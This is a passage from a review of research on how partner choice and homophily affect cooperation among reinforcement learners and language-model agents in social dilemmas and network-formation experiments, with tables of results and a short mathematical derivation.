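| Tie reviews per game | Cooperation after up to 200,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | Below 20% |
| 0.001 | About 95% |
| 0.01 to 0.06 | About 40% |
| 0.2 or more | 100% |

The high level of cooperation when rewiring is fast matches the model of Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, but the recovery when rewiring is very slow does not. Even at 0.001 reviews per game, a run of 200,000 episodes includes about 300,000 reviews, or roughly 60 for each pair of agents, so the network has time to change completely. The agents cut most of their ties, and Fan and colleagues attribute the recovery to how few neighbours remain. With few neighbours, a partner's last action is more likely to have been towards the agent itself, which may also make tit-for-tat more effective.

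These simulations used one set of learning parameters, and Fan and colleagues leave it to later work to test others.

### When keeping defectors together helps

In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) worked out mathematically how partner choice changes what agents learn. Their agents are simpler, as each has a probability of cooperating that doesn't depend on what its partner did before. In an episode, one agent plays a fixed number of rounds, and after each round a set rule determines whether it keeps its partner or gets a random new one. The agent then shifts its probability towards the actions that brought more reward, a method called policy gradient.

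Suppose an episode has two rounds. Let $m$ be the average probability of cooperating in the population and $V$ the variance of these probabilities. An agent's action in the first round affects how likely its second-round partner is to cooperate.

| The pair stays together if | Next partner's cooperation after cooperating | After defecting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated (out-for-tat) | $m+V$ | $m$ | $V$ |
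| Both defected (the reverse) | $m$ | $m-V$ | $V$ |
| Both did the same | $m+V$ | $m-V$ | $2V$ |
| Always, or never | $m$ | $m$ | $0$ |

Out-for-tat rewards cooperators by letting them keep partners who have just cooperated, who tend to be more cooperative than average. The reverse rule penalises defectors, because it leaves them with partners who have just defected and tend to be less cooperative than average. Russell and colleagues conclude that over two rounds, keeping defectors together promotes cooperation just as well as keeping cooperators together. The third row applies their method to strict homophily by strategy, which they don't consider. This combines the reward and the penalty, so the incentive to cooperate is twice as large as under either rule alone.

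In the models with copying, ties between defectors could help defection survive, because defectors had fewer cooperators to copy. Learners respond to their own payoffs, so they can learn from the same ties to stop defecting. But they need a way to leave defecting partners, and here a single cooperative act is enough. In *A Bad Barrel Spoils a Good Apple*, where homophilous ties were fixed, the less cooperative learners kept meeting each other and cooperated less.

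Cooperating costs $c$ in each of the two rounds, so under either of the first two rules the population moves towards cooperation if

$$bV > 2c.$$

If all agents are equally cooperative, $V$ is zero and choosing partners makes no difference. $V$ is the variance of numbers between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed 1/4, and $b$ must therefore be more than $8c$. (The paper gives a looser bound of $4c$.) Longer episodes relax this requirement, because a good partner can then stay for many rounds.

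In simulations of 1,000 agents with $b=3$ and $c=0.1$, out-for-tat and its reverse both produced one cluster of agents who nearly always cooperated and another of agents who nearly always defected. When pairs always stayed together or always separated, defection took over. The initial variance was 0.05, slightly below the 0.067 that the condition requires, so random variation in learning presumably increased the variance first. Another test supports this explanation, because when every agent started with a 50% chance of cooperating, a cooperative cluster appeared only if agents learned in large enough steps.

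The defecting cluster lasts partly because agents learn more slowly when their chance of cooperating is near 0% or 100%. Given the same incentive, an agent with a 5% chance of cooperating changes that chance about 28 times more slowly than one with a 50% chance. Fan and colleagues' learners reached full cooperation probably because they could also respond to a partner's last action, which made tit-for-tat possible.

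### Language models on fixed networks

Language models start with information about the prisoner's dilemma and how people behave. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (2024, published in PLOS ONE in 2025), Han, Battu and colleagues tested whether fixed ties help these models cooperate, as they had helped people. They repeated the ring experiments of Rand, Nowak and colleagues with GPT-3.5 (2022) and GPT-4 (2023). They prompted each model to pretend to be a human in a laboratory, using instructions close to those given to the human participants.

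On a ring of eight agents, with two neighbours each and $b/c=6$, people had kept cooperating. GPT-3.5 did not, and its cooperation rose and fell in alternate rounds. GPT-4 cooperated more with random partners than with fixed neighbours, while people did the opposite.

In longer rings of 25 agents, Han and colleagues varied $b/c$ and the number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time in every condition. GPT-4 cooperated often when it had two neighbours, especially if $b/c$ exceeded two, and much less when it had more neighbours. It responded to the number of neighbours roughly in line with Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule, although fixed ties themselves brought no benefit.

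A possible reason is that language models often defect permanently after a partner defects once, as they did in experiments cited by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. On a ring, one such reaction can end cooperation between two neighbours for the rest of the game, while an agent paired at random soon gets a new partner.

*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* (2026) reintroduces copying, with strategies that are prompts written in English, French or Hindi. Fifty agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on fixed networks while their prompts replicated and mutated for 100 generations. Cooperation persisted in every language and on every network. It was highest on scale-free networks, where a few agents have many connections, and fluctuated widely on complete and star networks.

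The result for scale-free networks resembles that of Santos and Pacheco, but the language of the prompts also mattered. Populations prompted in Hindi drifted towards defection, and those prompted in French were the most volatile. A theory based only on payoffs and ties would not predict these differences.

### Language models that change their ties

Ren and colleagues let language models choose their partners by reputation. Their 20 agents ran on GPT-4o mini, another 2024 model, and started with no ties. The prompts described some agents as prosocial and others as self-interested. After each encounter, an agent wrote a short assessment of its partner, for example that the partner was too self-centred, and gave it a score from $-1$ to 1. The agent also assessed its own reputation and decided whether to meet that partner again. Agents that were satisfied or dissatisfied with a partner could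 gossip about it to others, who might then drop their own ties to it.

The agents played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which they decided whether to join an energy-saving programme, and a game in which a trustee could keep or break a promise to an investor. The table gives the cooperation rates over the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
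|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Without either | 9% | 19% | 17% |

With the full system, cooperators formed dense clusters and agents with bad reputations became isolated. Gossip made little difference. About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so it rarely warned agents about a bad partner.

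Reputations mattered, but the experiment can't show how much of their effect came from changing ties. An agent that writes about its own reputation may cooperate to protect it, even with partners it can't leave. None of the four conditions combined reputations with a fixed network, which would have separated the two effects.

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2025), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, used small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Eight agents each start with \$1 and play for 16 rounds. In each round, an agent can pay \$0.05 per neighbour to give every neighbour \$0.10, or pay nothing. It may then get a chance to drop a neighbour or add a new one, based on the other agent's last choice. The table shows how often each model cooperated in games where each of four models ran two of the eight agents.

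| | Small-world start | Scale-free start | Random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours per agent at the start | 6.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 97% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 | 44% | 53% | 81% |
| Phi-3 | 28% | 31% | 37% |
| All four | 66% | 70% | 76% |

Fardnia and colleagues attribute the random network's higher cooperation to its structure, but the networks also differed in their number of ties. In the small-world network, nearly every agent was tied to all the others. Agents had to defect when they couldn't afford to cooperate. An agent with six neighbours pays \$0.30 per round to cooperate and runs out of money after three rounds if nobody cooperates in return, while an agent with two neighbours can last ten rounds. Some of the defection in the small-world network may therefore have been forced.

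When all eight agents ran on the same model, networks of Mistral or Llama 3 agents tended to gain ties, while networks of Gemma 3 agents, which cooperated less, tended to lose them. Every condition allowed rewiring, so there is no comparison with a fixed network.

The wording of the prompt also affected cooperation. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 93% when told to maximise society's wealth, and 89% when told to maximise their own. An instruction to be selfish can increase cooperation, perhaps because it leads a model to take future rounds into account.

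All these dilemma experiments used models released by 2025, and even models of similar age behaved very differently. Phi-3 did not match Mistral's near-perfect cooperation, for example, so none of the figures is a reliable guide to how newer models will behave.

### Whom language models link to

The agents in these dilemmas judged partners mainly by their behaviour. Other studies instead give language models information about potential partners' traits and have them choose whom to connect with.

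Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million partner choices from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout, models from 2024 and 2025. In the main experiments, an agent joining a growing network sees up to 50 members and picks three. It sees how many connections each member has and one trait, such as gender or political orientation.

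All four models tended to choose the members with the most connections when given only the number of connections each member had. When also given a trait, they chose less by popularity and more by similarity. Political orientation had the strongest effect, and gender and education had the weakest. GPT-4o mini sorted the network almost completely by nearly every trait, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did so for politics but much less for gender.

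Agents described as male chose female partners more often than female agents chose male ones, and agents without a college degree chose graduates more often than graduates chose them. The more sought-after groups ended up with more ties. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert warn that such preferences could give some groups a lasting advantage in networks that AI agents build.

Even a trivial trait can affect which partners AI agents choose. Papachristou and Yuan (2024), in *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, gave each of 50 agents a random hobby, home location and favourite colour, and let each form up to five ties. The agents sorted themselves about as strongly by favourite colour as by hobby. A randomly assigned lucky number had much less influence.

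Language models also chose contacts for people in real networks. In Facebook data from three American colleges and phone records from Andorra, similarity usually influenced their choices most. At Caltech, for example, raising a candidate's similarity by one standard deviation multiplied the odds that GPT-4o mini would choose them by about 8. The same increase in popularity multiplied the odds by 1.4, and in shared contacts by about 1.6.

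In a company network, however, where the only trait was whether someone was a manager or a subordinate, all five models tended to choose people of the other rank. Papachristou and Yuan interpret this as employees seeking managers who could help their careers. Homophily in these models therefore depends on the setting, and may give way when a different kind of partner looks more useful, much as it does for defectors who prefer cooperators.

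### Ties that grow out of conversation

An agent that must choose partners from a list of their traits may use those traits because it has little other information. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) removed the list in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They gave 50 agents different personalities, memories that grew over time, and three platforms for public posts, private messages and group chats. The agents had no task and could contact anyone or nobody. Most ran on Qwen3.5, a model from February 2026, and the researchers ran the same world ten times.

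In every run, agents first talked to many others and then settled into a few lasting pairs. They showed no preference for agents from their own region and only weakly tended to link to agents with similar personalities. Pairs that formed in at least four of the ten runs were 1.9 times as common as expected from how sociable each agent was.

The emotions and traits that agents expressed in their first two hours of contact predicted which pairs would last. Alisch and colleagues measured these from activity inside the model. Two agents that expressed similar emotions unusually strongly were 1.24 times as likely as average to become a lasting pair, and those that expressed similar traits unusually strongly were 1.30 times as likely.

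This can also be described as homophily based on behaviour in conversation instead of a label. The early similarity may not cause pairs to last, though. It predicted lasting pairs no better than how much the two agents talked once in contact did, so both may be signs of a conversation that was already going well.

The contrast with the studies that used lists is also inexact, because Alisch and colleagues looked at region and personality, while politics was the strongest trait in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's study. The results also depended on the model. Agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September 2026, had more connections and kept more lasting partners than those on Qwen3.5. With Llama 4 Scout, the first conversation no longer predicted which pairs would last.

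### Weaker agents in central positions

When agents prefer popular partners, influence can concentrate in a few agents, who may not be the most capable. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied this in networks that grew over 100 steps while agents answered questions together or debated. Each agent that received a message decided how much more communication to accept from the sender. They measured influence by comparing how much an agent sent with how much it received.

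When the agents differed only in their underlying model, the stronger model usually became more influential. This happened with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and a larger and a smaller Llama model.

Assigned roles could override the advantage of a stronger model. Agents told to explain answers became more influential than agents told to verify them, even when the verifiers ran on the stronger model. Likewise, agents told to argue for a position became more influential than agents told to argue against it, even when the opponents ran on the stronger model. Part of the gap may arise because an explainer has more to send than a verifier. The experiment also made agents of already prominent types more likely to come up as candidates for new connections, so its rules helped early leads grow.

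Correct answers spread through the network over five rounds of communication when reliable agents were central, but false claims spread when less reliable agents were central. Reducing communication from explainers to verifiers improved accuracy when the less reliable agents were central and lowered it when the reliable ones were.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy call the dominance of weaker agents a glass-ceiling effect, after the barriers that keep some groups of people out of senior positions. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (2026) notes that homophily, unequal group sizes and a preference for popular partners can together produce such barriers in human networks. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found both homophily and a preference for popular partners in language models, so a population with a large majority group could develop the same barriers without assigned roles.

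### Similar partners and copied strategies

None of these experiments combines a preference for similar partners with the copying of successful strategies.

| Study | How agents get partners | How behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Learned rules about cooperation and defection | Learning from own rewards |
| Russell and colleagues | Fixed rules based on both agents' actions | Learning from own rewards |
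| Han and colleagues | Fixed ring or random meetings | Responses to past rounds |
| *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* | Fixed networks | Prompts replicate and mutate |
| Ren and colleagues | Reputation | Responses to encounters and gossip |
| Fardnia and colleagues | Last action | Responses to past rounds |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert; Papachristou and Yuan | Traits and network position | No game |
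| Alisch and colleagues | Free conversation | No game |

Fan and colleagues describe a 2024 model by Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini in which agents learned how to choose partners but still copied each other's strategies, and reached full cooperation. The model builds on one by Santos and colleagues, in which agents try to leave defectors and have no visible traits.

The literature lacks an experiment in which agents with visible labels choose their partners and play for payoffs, and successful strategies spread. GPT-4o mini strongly prefers agents that share its label, but this would help cooperators only if label and strategy stayed correlated, which depends on what agents copy.

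Copying among language-model agents could work in two ways. If an operator duplicates a successful agent's entire prompt, the copy gets that agent's persona and strategy, like offspring in the model of Antal and colleagues. If an agent adopts only a successful neighbour's strategy, it keeps its own persona, and the correlation between persona and strategy fades.

Such an experiment would also need a fixed network and a randomly rewired network for comparison. It should record the offers that agents refuse, to show whether defectors link to each other because they prefer similar partners or because other agents reject them.

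Coordination games should be tested separately. Alisch and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which language models converged on shared names for things, but those agents met in a pool and had no lasting ties. If they could leave partners who used a different name, two groups might keep separate conventions, as in the models where agents rewire towards similar others.
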